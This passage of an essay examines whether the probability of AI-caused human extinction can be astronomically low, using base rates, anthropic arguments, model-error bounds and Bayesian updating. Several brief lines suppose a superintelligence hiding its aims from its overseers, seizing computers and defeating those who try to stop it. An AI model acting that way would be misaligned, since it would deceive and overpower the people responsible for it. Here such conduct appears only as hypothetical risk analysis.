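The estimates for inventions depend on how many inventions one counts. Freitas-Groff starts from a prior that adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary non-extinction to the record, so after n inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). Seven inventions give about 6% and 81 give 0.6%, roughly the two ends of his range. A short list is also weak evidence against a high risk per invention. If every threatening invention had a 48% chance of killing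 everyone, humanity would still have about a 1% chance of surviving seven of them.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and one of his averages must be wrong, because the geometric mean he gives for current AI systems is higher than the highest number in that class. His list of other extinction threats includes both the collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly probability of 10^-660, and biological terrorism, at about one in 90,000. The prior for AI therefore depends on which threats AI is compared to, and someone who wanted an astronomically low one could get it by choosing the collapse of the vacuum.

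He has a good answer to the complaint about tennis, though. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. If the weights are one's credence that each class captures what drives the outcome, even a 10% weight on the species class, at his average of 6.7%, adds 0.67 percentage points to the total. That contribution falls below one in a million only if the credence is under about 1 in 67,000. A sceptic can dispute the 6.7%, but would have to be very confident to dismiss the comparison altogether.

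Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that a superhuman AI would come to control. His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%, far above his figures for extinction. He concludes that the probability of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between his estimates for extinction and those for AI control of resources.

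### Failed prophecies

Many sceptics use only one of these classes, the record of people predicting disaster. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Ronald Bailey cites three examples. The philosopher Bertrand Russell in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against the human race surviving the century, the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions to die of famine in the 1970s, and the geologist Colin Campbell thought that a peak in oil production around 2022 might even lead to human extinction. CSIS, a Washington think tank, adds in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that companies and commentators have learned to use apocalyptic warnings to get attention.

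*Memetic Judo #1* replies to the inductive argument that new predictions of human extinction are dubious because all the earlier ones were wrong. It accepts the reasoning as valid but calls it weak. Alexander is much less patient with it in a later post on Astral Codex Ten. He had seen someone argue that AI would be safe because people once worried about coffee, and he couldn't see how one false alarm was evidence of anything. He points out that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions before the First World War. Anyone using the false alarms as a guide, he says, would have to show that they are more common than ignored warnings, and nobody has done so. He also admits that his own side does something similar when it points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

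Alexander's examples are a good reply to Bailey's list, which mixes extinction with famine. They are a weaker reply to a sceptic who counts only predictions that everyone will die, because all of those were wrong. This sceptic can point to a resemblance between the arguments without claiming that AI itself resembles oil or nuclear weapons. Intelligent people have repeatedly had a plausible case for imminent doom and an explanation of why it was different from earlier false alarms. Russell could have said, correctly, that nuclear weapons were unprecedented. If being unprecedented exempts a prediction from comparison with past ones, their failure can never count against a new prediction.

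People who refuse to use base rates also have little to rely on except their intuitions. Freitas-Groff quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that forecasts based on similar past cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the current case. Forecasts based on past cases usually feel wrong to planners, so the feeling that AI is special is weak evidence that it is. Some critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, conclude that no estimate of the risk is good enough to base policy on.

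I think this is a good reason to discount experts' alarm, perhaps by a lot, but it can't make the risk astronomically low. Russell gave humanity a 25% chance of survival, so its survival was only four times as likely if there was no danger as if he was right. After a thousand such failed predictions, Laplace's estimate of the chance that the next one comes true would still be about one in a thousand. Getting it down to one in a billion would take about a billion failures.

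The record of predictions of technological apocalypse is also fairly short. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the first such fear to become popular arose right after the First World War. Intellectuals had earlier discussed whether industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but hardly anyone else worried about it. Because the failed predictions span only a century and many concern the same few dangers, they are much weaker evidence than one would expect from their number.

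In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker accepts that things usually carry on roughly as they were, and that expecting this is a reasonable default for most questions. He thinks the default fails for situations outside past experience. That seems right, and it is a reason to be less sure of a low estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show that a high one is correct.

### The anthropic shadow

The sceptic's record of extinction predictions could not include one that came true, because nobody would have survived to record it. Any record of disasters has the same gap, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the resulting bias in humanity's record of survival.

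Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical estimates of how likely the worst disasters are will be too low, because people can only study the past of a planet where they survived. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in every million years, and a 10% chance that humanity survives one. Out of a thousand planets like ours, 500 have no eruption over a million years. The other 500 do, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with people, and 50 of them, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their geological record. The true chance was one in two, so the survivors' record understates it by a factor of 5.5.

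In general, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets that find an eruption in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share approaches zero as Q does, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should put no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They were writing mainly about natural dangers, and they think evidence from elsewhere can partly overcome the problem. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, where an explosion would not have wiped out observers on Earth.

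*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that there is no such bias. Surviving for a long time is evidence that deadly events are rare, and the argument for the shadow leaves this evidence out. Suppose geologists find that one eruption occurred in the last eleven periods of a million years each. The naive estimate of P is 1/11, and the shadow argument suggests correcting it to 1/2. With Q still at 10%, the two hypotheses compare as follows.

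| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among planets where people survive, a record with one eruption favours the higher rate. But hardly any planets with that rate still have people on them, and once the geologists account for this, the evidence strongly favours the naive estimate. If people survive all k eruptions in n periods, the probability of that record is proportional to P^k (1 − P)^(n−k) Q^k. The factor Q^k doesn't depend on P, so it doesn't affect which value of P fits best.

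Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth's history. Her existence doesn't depend on whether eruptions killed everyone on Earth, so no part of that history is hidden from her. She should therefore estimate P from the record in the ordinary way. Jack, on Earth, has the same record. The only important thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, which seems to give him no evidence about volcanoes. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar argument from probability theory.

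This seems convincing to me, though Thomas admits that one step is controversial, which is how a person should reason when the number of people who exist depends on the chance they are trying to estimate. If he is right, even the small correction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made for observer bias was unnecessary, and humanity's 200,000 years of survival are straightforward evidence of a low natural risk, even though we couldn't have observed anything else.

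However, this does little to help the sceptic about AI. Humanity has never lived through a period with a superintelligence, so n is zero. The formula then gives the same probability for every value of P, and a shadow has no evidence to distort.

### Reasoning from our place among observers

Some philosophers and physicists think our position in history is evidence about how long humanity will last. In their doomsday argument, they assume we have no special reason to think we were born unusually early or late among all the people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If humanity fills the galaxy with trillions of trillions more, everyone alive now will have been among the first tiny fraction of people born. That would be a strange coincidence, so they conclude that such a future is unlikely.

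Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, derives a formula for this. If r people have been born so far, the chance that at least B more will follow is

r / (r + B)

With 140 million births a year, that gives about a 0.14% chance that humanity ends within a year. Simpson allows for uncertainty about how many people have ever lived and gets an annual risk of about 0.2%, or 13% by 2100. If births continue at the present rate, humanity has an even chance of lasting another 700 years.

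This is the same formula as Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, with births in place of years. Counting years gave a risk of about 5 × 10^-6 a year. Counting births gives a risk about 280 times as high, because births are now about 280 times as frequent as they were on average over the last 200,000 years. The estimate therefore depends on which unit is counted, which is another form of the reference-class problem.

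The usual objection is that a person is more likely to exist if more people exist. If one possible future contains a thousand times as many people as another, a person in it is a thousand times less likely to be among the first 100 billion, but was also a thousand times more likely to exist. The two effects cancel out, so our place in history is not evidence about the future.

Simpson replies that a universe can contain many observers without any civilisation being large. Imagine a million balls divided equally among urns, with the balls in each urn numbered from 1. If each urn holds 100 balls, 10,000 balls are numbered 20, but if each holds 100,000, only ten are. Drawing a 20 therefore favours small urns by a thousand to one. In the same way, our early place in our civilisation favours small civilisations, however many observers there are in total.

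But Simpson reaches this result by fixing the total number of balls, so that smaller urns mean more urns. The number of civilisations presumably depends on planets and biology, and it's hard to see why there should be fewer civilisations because each will later grow large. If we fix the number of urns instead, there are as many balls numbered 20 whether the urns are large or small, and the original objection works again. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, also thinks the original doomsday argument has a crucial flaw. He develops a related argument that avoids the flaw, which starts from how unlikely it is that we are among the most important people who will ever exist. He thinks one can resist this argument too.

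The same kind of reasoning can make superintelligence look unlikely. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that each of us should reason as if our present moment of experience were drawn at random from all experience, with larger minds counting for more. Without that weighting, being human would already be a strange coincidence, because animals vastly outnumber humans. He then argues that if anyone creates a conscious superintelligence, many more will probably follow, and their minds will account for nearly all the experience that ever occurs. Human experience would then be very untypical. Since we should expect to be typical, he concludes that superintelligence will probably never exist.

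Pereira doesn't put a number on this, but hardly any other argument leads so directly to an astronomically low probability. Suppose the two futures start out equally likely, and human minds would have a thousandth of all experience if superintelligence arrived and all of it otherwise. Finding ourselves human would then cut the probability of superintelligence from 50% to about 0.1%. If the human share were one in a trillion, the probability would fall to about one in a trillion.

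Pereira's argument faces the same objection as the doomsday argument, since a future containing more experience also offers more chances to exist. It also requires a superintelligence to be conscious, and Pereira replies to the philosopher John Searle's argument that no digital computer could be. Even if the reasoning is sound, it is not very reassuring, because it leaves open what would prevent superintelligence, and Pereira mentions that humanity might destroy itself first. An unconscious superintelligence that killed everyone would also fit his premises, because human minds would remain typical of all the minds there had ever been.

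The doomsday argument also leads to strange conclusions about ordinary chances. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether humanity dies out next year or fills the galaxy. The argument implies that we should be almost certain before the toss that humanity will die out, since otherwise we would be absurdly early in human history. Thomas thinks we should trust the known chance, and that it would be unfortunate if our views about a coin depended on how many people would exist after it landed.

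## Why a tiny probability depends on the model being right

Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from repeated trials, as people can with coin tosses. A figure such as one in a trillion therefore has to come from an argument, which may contain mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that when the calculated probability of a disaster is very small, most of the risk can come from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

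Experts who calculate the probability of a disaster are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at 10^-12, there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is badly flawed, and there is one chance in a thousand of the disaster if it is. The first term is about 10^-12. The second is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6. The total is about one in a million, a million times the calculated figure.

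The calculated figure has almost no effect on that answer. If the experts had arrived at 10^-50, the total would still be one in a million. The original 10^-12 is believable only if the second term is also smaller than 10^-12, for example because the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are both below one in a million.

A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the experts thought. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but a risk of 10^-12 can hardly be any lower, so almost any value for the risk if the argument is flawed will raise the total. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. If someone has an argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but there is a 10% chance that the argument fails and a 50% chance that humanity survives if it does, the probability of extinction falls to 95%.

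The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that gives a risk of 10^-9, which their method raises to 10^-6. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and people should take the report at face value, the overall probability is about 10^-7, a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues separate an argument into a background theory, a model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct, then

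P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Capable people have failed at each of these. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, more than a hundred times too young, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

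The paper also lists error rates from several fields. Researchers estimated from a large database of biomedical articles that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, though they know that a wrong dose can kill. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits of working spreadsheets found mistakes in around 88% of them.

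Most of those errors were slips in rounding or copying, and an error in the third digit barely changes a tiny probability. A flaw matters for the formula only if it makes the estimate worthless, and nobody has measured how common such flaws are. One in a thousand seems a fair guess for careful physics, but it is surely far too low for Grilo's extrapolation from two centuries of war deaths to human extinction.

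### The case of the particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on a real dispute. Some people feared that two particle colliders, RHIC at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the LHC at CERN, might destroy the Earth. The colliders might create a black hole, for example, or strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, and that the Moon and the stars have survived them. In 1999 one group used this reasoning to put the risk from strange matter at less than 2 × 10^-9 per year of RHIC's operation.

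Their analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety argument ignored the anthropic shadow, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 10^-12 a year. Ord and colleagues treat the episode as a proven flaw in an important safety report. If Thomas is right that the shadow doesn't exist, the report may not have been flawed, and the episode is better evidence that experts can disagree about whether a safety argument works.

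Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth, each of which applies if the one before it fails. Several physical theories imply that small black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then the ones made by cosmic rays would have been as dangerous to the Earth as any made in a collider. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

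Giddings and Mangano didn't publish a probability. But Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts should treat such cases. The study also cites a remark the physicist Lisa Randall made in another context, that predicting a low risk means nothing when the assumptions behind the prediction are far more uncertain than that.

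Ord and colleagues then asked how reliable the LHC's safety case would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety case was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would have to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the chance of a flaw was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument.

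This is an odd way to assign the burden of proof. A flaw in a proof that colliders are safe isn't a reason to expect a black hole, and even someone who had never read the safety report would have had grounds to doubt that one would destroy the planet. The LHC's safe operation since then hardly settles the matter, because everyone would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been one in several million.

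### Grilo's estimate for nuclear war

Grilo put the risk of human extinction through nuclear war at 5.93 × 10^-12 a year between 2025 and 2050. He got this by combining two figures. One was his estimate of 6.36 × 10^-14 for war in general. The other was a chain of three probabilities:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10^-6 = 5.53 × 10^-10

Grilo's estimate uses three probabilities. The first is the yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, which he took from Metaculus. The second is the chance that the world would then produce too little food for everyone, which he got from a simulation that varied the number of detonations, the share aimed at cities and the amount of soot they would send into the upper atmosphere. The third is the chance that such a famine would kill everyone. Grilo then took the geometric mean of the two figures, which gives the lower one far more influence than an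 ordinary average would. The ordinary average would have been 47 times higher.

The estimate is tiny mostly because of the 10^-6, which has little to do with famine. Grilo chose that figure because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. One reader objected that this is the risk to a species in ordinary times, and that by the same reasoning nuclear war would add nothing to the existing danger to humanity. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that only a severe food shortage would make them as vulnerable as a typical species. He also meant the figure to cover anything he hadn't thought of.

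Suppose Grilo were 99.9% sure of his guess that such a famine would have a 10^-6 chance of causing extinction, but saw a 0.1% chance that the right figure was 1 in 100. His overall chance of extinction given a famine would rise to about 1.1 × 10^-5, and the chain would give an annual risk of about 6 × 10^-9, roughly a thousand times his final estimate.

Stephen Clare asked how the estimate accounted for model uncertainty, since giving almost any weight to more pessimistic models would raise it enormously. Another reader asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion predictions on unrelated subjects and expect to be wrong only once. Grilo replied that there are infinitely many orders of magnitude between zero and any small number, so he could be very uncertain and still have a very low best guess. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, he also suspects that people tend to pick probabilities between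 1% and 99% for things they don't understand because that range covers nearly all of a linear scale, although a logarithmic scale extends without limit below 1%.

He is right about the scale, and people probably do overestimate some remote risks for this reason. But very low possible values can't cancel out higher ones, because probabilities average on the ordinary scale, not the logarithmic one. Someone who thinks the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 10^-20, 10^-12 or 10^-4 should put it at about 3 × 10^-5. Changing the 10^-20 to 10^-200 makes no difference. When a reader made the same point with other numbers, Grilo agreed, but said he expected his estimate to stay astronomically low. To keep his estimate at 5.93 × 10^-12, he has to think there is less than one chance in 1.6 million that the true risk is as high as one in 100,000 a year.

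He defended this kind of confidence by arguing that the human body is complicated too, yet the probability that someone will naturally grow to ten metres is astronomically low. His critics replied that people have measured a great many humans, and that other evidence also rules out giants, since muscles could not support such a body and nobody grows fast enough or lives long enough to reach that size.

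Human height shows how badly a curve can do on its own. One critic took the average man to be 172 cm tall, with a standard deviation of 8 cm. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a man reaching 242 cm is then about one in 10^18. With 70 million boys born a year, the world should see one such man roughly every 13 billion years, but several people born since 1980 have grown taller than that. Some probably had medical conditions that the curve doesn't represent. Grilo replied that his method would not have made this mistake, because he fitted his curves to the most extreme wars, whereas the height curve describes ordinary men. That is a fair defence, but a curve fitted to extreme cases can still miss a cause that was absent from all of them.

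Grilo also found it hard to believe that his model had missed nearly all of the risk. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in short-range forecasting tournaments, had put the risk of nuclear extinction at the equivalent of 3.57 × 10^-6 a year. If they were right, he said, his model must have missed 99.9998% of the risk. His critic thought this was normal for a model with such a low output. If a program that should produce random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, the chance of that by luck is 10^-200, so practically all of the probability of seeing that output comes from the possibility of a bug.

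Grilo agreed that an estimate of 10^-20 for nuclear war would be far too confident, and said he would have gone many orders of magnitude below 10^-11 if he had ignored the possibility that his model was wrong. So he accepts that estimates should allow for model error, but disagrees about how large the allowance should be.

### How much evidence would change the estimate

Someone who assigns a very small probability to a claim should also think it unlikely that they will later assign it a much larger one. Carlsmith points out that people should see at most a 1/x chance of their credence later becoming x times as large. A credence today should equal the average of one's possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is. So if there is a chance q that a credence p will rise to xp, then p must be at least q × xp, which means q can't exceed 1/x.

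His example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later thought even that was too high. With that estimate, Thorstad should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that evidence will ever bring him to 0.2%. In 2023, Carlsmith imagined a sceptic with the same estimate seeing GPT-6, then a future model, and starting to think the risk might be 1%. If GPT-6's abilities changed the sceptic's mind, the sceptic should have given them less than a one in 50,000 chance beforehand. A comment on *AI Doom and David Hume* makes the similar point that someone who sees a 10% chance of justifiably reaching a 5% credence in doom is already committed to a credence of at least 0.5%.

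The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone who puts its probability at 99.99% should think there is less than a 1% chance that they will ever come down to 99%. The rule does allow some predictable changes of mind. Carlsmith describes a person in a boat who thinks there is probably a waterfall ahead, and a small chance that it is big enough to kill them. They can expect to get a little more worried as they go on without seeing a sign that the river is clear. Similarly, a sceptic who expects powerful AI but doubts that it will be dangerous can expect to worry slightly more as it gets closer.

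Clare used this kind of reasoning against Grilo's war estimate. An annual risk of 6.36 × 10^-14 means an extinction-level war about once in 16 trillion years. Clare thought a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and active research on biological weapons didn't look that safe. He said it would take a "galactically-enormous update" to get from that estimate to a risk he would find reasonable.

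Under Bayes' rule, the new odds of a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence worth one bit doubles the odds. The table shows how much evidence it would take to reach a probability of 1% from several starting points.

| Starting probability | What it refers to | Factor needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.36 × 10^-14 | Grilo, extinction through war, per year | 1.6 × 10^11 | 37 |
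| 5.93 × 10^-12 | Grilo, extinction through nuclear war, per year | 1.7 × 10^9 | 31 |
| 10^-7 | Grilo, extinction from any cause, per year | 1.0 × 10^5 | 17 |
| 2 × 10^-7 | Thorstad, AI catastrophe | 5.1 × 10^4 | 16 |

Thirty-seven bits is less evidence than it sounds, because people often get more than 20 bits in a few seconds. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. Before he speaks, the odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are perhaps one to a million. Afterwards, the listener would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name. Hearing the name has multiplied the odds by 20 million, which is about 24 bits.

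So strong enough evidence can overcome a very small prior. But Xu's evidence is so strong because he could have said about a million other things, and a person with another name would hardly ever pick his. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, notes that such evidence is common when sources are mostly honest and the prior is tiny, as with names and capital cities, but that much other evidence is weak. Whether a war could kill everyone, for example, is a yes-or-no question that experts can easily get wrong. If they would raise a false alarm one time in a hundred, their alarm can multiply the odds by at most a hundred, or less than seven bits. Getting to 37 bits would take six groups of experts independently reaching the same view, and in practice experts read each other's work.

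This makes Grilo's war figure almost immune to the kind of evidence people are likely to get before a catastrophe. Suppose investigators discovered that a state had built a biological weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in any given year. Someone whose credence was really 6.36 × 10^-14 must have thought beforehand that the chance of such a discovery was less than one in a billion.

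Grilo also lacked evidence strong enough to justify starting with such a low prior, since curves that imply far higher risks fit the record of wars almost equally well. A commenter on Xu's post warns that someone who seems to have trillion-to-one evidence on both sides of a question shouldn't let the two cancel out, because they have almost certainly misread one of them. The warning applies to anyone who trusts a tiny prior and then meets strong evidence of danger.

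Grilo replied to Clare that Carlsmith's rule applies to a person's best guess, and that his figure for war was only a prior. He hadn't meant it even as a starting point for formal updating, though he saw some merit in using it that way. The distinction is reasonable, and *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* notes that it's unclear what a prior means for AI, which may be one reason estimates differ so much. But Grilo did use the prior to calculate his estimate for nuclear war, 5.93 × 10^-12, and it would still take 31 bits to raise that estimate to 1%.

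The objection has much less force against the low figures for AI. Sixteen or 17 bits of evidence is less than you get from learning a stranger's name, and a sceptic can say that a demonstration of AI systems deceiving their makers and seizing computers would be strong enough evidence. But the sceptic must be very confident that they will never see anything like it.

Carlsmith doesn't want people to apply the rule too rigidly. He imagines someone who puts the probability that the next US president will be a potato at one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. It would be silly to insist that this person must have received ten-billion-to-one evidence in the meantime, because neither number was a serious estimate. Carlsmith put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021, and more than doubled it soon afterwards. He thinks that when people find an old number was wrong, it is best to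 say "oops" and change it. Many tiny probabilities may be like the ones for the potato president. If so, they show that someone finds an outcome absurd, and they shouldn't be treated as estimates.

### When every doubt adds risk

The argument from model error can support absurd conclusions. Nobody can be completely sure that ghosts don't exist. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the case against ghosts is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that they would kill everyone if it is, then ghosts pose a one in a million risk of human extinction. The same calculation works for psychic mind control or any other invented disaster.

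If there are ten million different stories about what will kill everyone next year, they can't all have a one-in-a-million chance of coming true. Only one of them can come true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and these would add up to 1,000%. Most invented disasters must therefore be far less likely than one in a million, however fallible science may be.

Philosophers call an extreme version of the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands ten dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. No matter how unlikely this is, he can make the expected harm outweigh the loss of ten dollars by threatening more people. Someone who multiplies a fixed small probability by whatever stakes they hear about will therefore pay anyone who makes a large enough threat.

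Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an adjustment that prevents this. He treats an estimate of an action's value as a noisy measurement, and combines it with a prior about how much good actions usually do. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error as large as X itself. Each source of information gets a weight of one over its variance, so the prior gets 1 and the claim gets 1/X². The adjusted value is

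(X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

A claimed value of 1 is reduced to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Past a certain point, a larger claim counts for less, so the mugger gains nothing by claiming more.

Grilo uses this against the curves that give a high risk of extinction through war. He thinks the weight a model deserves depends partly on its predictions, so a model that gives an implausibly high risk should lose credibility. This is sound in general, just as people rightly trust a thermometer less if it shows 400 degrees in the garden. But Karnofsky's result depends on a prior that makes large values extremely unlikely, and on an error that grows as fast as the claim. Grilo and Clare disagree about whether a prior for wars should be like that, so the adjustment can't settle their disagreement.

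Extinction also differs from the mugging, where the mugger chooses the stakes and can always add more victims. About eight billion people are alive whatever anyone says about AI, so a person who counts only them has no inflated number to discount. Karnofsky's worry is more relevant to the bigger numbers that come from counting future generations.

### The humble cosmologist

A similar problem arises without a mugger. titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, imagines a journalist who asks a cosmologist for the probability that the universe is a computer simulation and that its makers will switch it off. The cosmologist says he has no idea. When the journalist insists on numbers, he spreads his credence evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude. He gives a 1% chance that the risk is between 10^-100 and 10^-99, 1% that it is between 10^-99 and 10^-98, and so on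 up to 1% that it is between 10% and 100%.

The cosmologist's median is 10^-50. The journalist calculates the average instead, and reports that a leading cosmologist puts the risk of shutdown at one in 230. About nine tenths of that figure comes from the highest of the hundred ranges. The cosmologist is horrified, because he only meant to say that he didn't know the risk.

titotal thinks the number would lead to terrible decisions. Suppose the cosmologist could activate a device that would hypnotise any makers of the simulation into protecting humanity forever, but that had a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. By the journalist's reckoning he should do it, because the risk would fall from one in 230 to one in 1,000. titotal wouldn't press the button, and few people would.

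The journalist's arithmetic is correct, so the mistake must be in what the cosmologist told him. A 1% credence that the danger is above 10% is a substantial claim about the universe, and the cosmologist had no grounds for it. His answer also depends on where he stopped. For credence spread evenly over orders of magnitude from a lowest risk a up to 1, the average is

−1 / ln(a)

With a lower limit of a = 10^-100, the average is one in 230, and with a = 10^-1000 it is one in 2,300. Grilo points out that nothing justifies any particular lower limit, and that the average approaches zero as the limit does. Another reader tried the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use to assume as little as possible, and got 50%. A cosmologist who knew nothing about simulations could therefore get almost any answer between zero and a half, depending on the prior, and would have no reason to prefer one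 in 230.

A third reader thought the journalist should have reported that an expert saw a 1% chance that we live in a very dangerous world. The sensible response would be to find out whether the expert had thought carefully about the 1% and, if so, to investigate. That would take fewer resources than building hypnosis devices.

### What limits the inflation

Ord and colleagues answer the worry that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody can show that dropping one is perfectly safe, but without any plausible way for it to destroy the world, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. In the formula, the risk if the safety argument is flawed is whatever probability of disaster a person should assign after setting that argument aside, not a fixed one in a thousand. For pencils and ghosts, that probability is still practically zero because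 nobody has a reason to expect disaster.

Experience can lower the probability further. Grilo notes that if the annual risk of shutdown were one in 230, the universe would have had essentially no chance of lasting 13.8 billion years. Cosmic rays have long caused collisions like those in colliders without disaster. This kind of evidence holds even if the theory behind a safety argument is wrong, because it doesn't depend on knowing why the disaster didn't happen.

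Independent arguments help as well. If three arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and nothing that makes one fail makes the others more likely to fail, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano were trying to achieve this for black holes. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other teams repeat the calculations, and setting a group of devil's advocates against the group that makes the estimate. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

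Grilo's 111 curves don't provide this protection, although he described them as 111 models. They all use the same death tolls, adjustment for civilians and assumption that the future will resemble the years since 1816, so an error in any of these would make every curve unreliable.

A sceptic about the risk from superintelligence can't point to a harmless record, as with cosmic rays, or to the lack of a mechanism, as with the pencil. People have described in some detail how a system that outwits its makers might kill them, and some of the people building AI systems find this plausible. The sceptic may have good answers, but if those answers were wrong, the remaining risk would be much larger than it is for ghosts.

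titotal gives an example of how this works out. A woman called Harriet is undecided between three views of AI. She gives 5% credence to a view on which disaster is almost certain, 70% to one on which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to one on which current AI is mostly hype and the chance is one in a trillion. Her overall probability is

0.05 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 10^-12 ≈ 5.7%

Her one-in-a-trillion estimate contributes almost nothing to the total, so she could raise it to one in a million with almost no effect. To bring her overall figure below one in a million, she would have to give the first view a probability of less than one in a million and the second less than one in 10,000. So an argument that AI is harmless can justify an astronomically low estimate of the risk only for someone who is almost completely certain that the argument is right.

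## Multiplying the conditions for extinction

Many sceptics arrive at a low estimate by listing everything that would have to go wrong. People would have to work out how to build a superintelligence, and then choose to build it. Its aims would have to conflict with ours. It would then have to hide this from the people watching it, defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and kill even people in the most remote places. Any of these might not happen, so the chance of all six is smaller than the chance of any one.

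The rule for combining the steps is a theorem of probability:

P(all of them) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

When the probabilities of the steps to extinction are multiplied, each one after the first must be the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. This rule is undisputed, but the result depends heavily on the probabilities used.

| Chance of each of six steps | Chance of all six |
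|---|---|
| 1% | 10^-12 |
| 10% | 10^-6 |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

A long list is therefore not enough to make the risk astronomically low. If every step is a coin toss, it takes 40 steps to bring the probability down to 10^-12. A sceptic who lists six steps needs a reason to think some of them are very unlikely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

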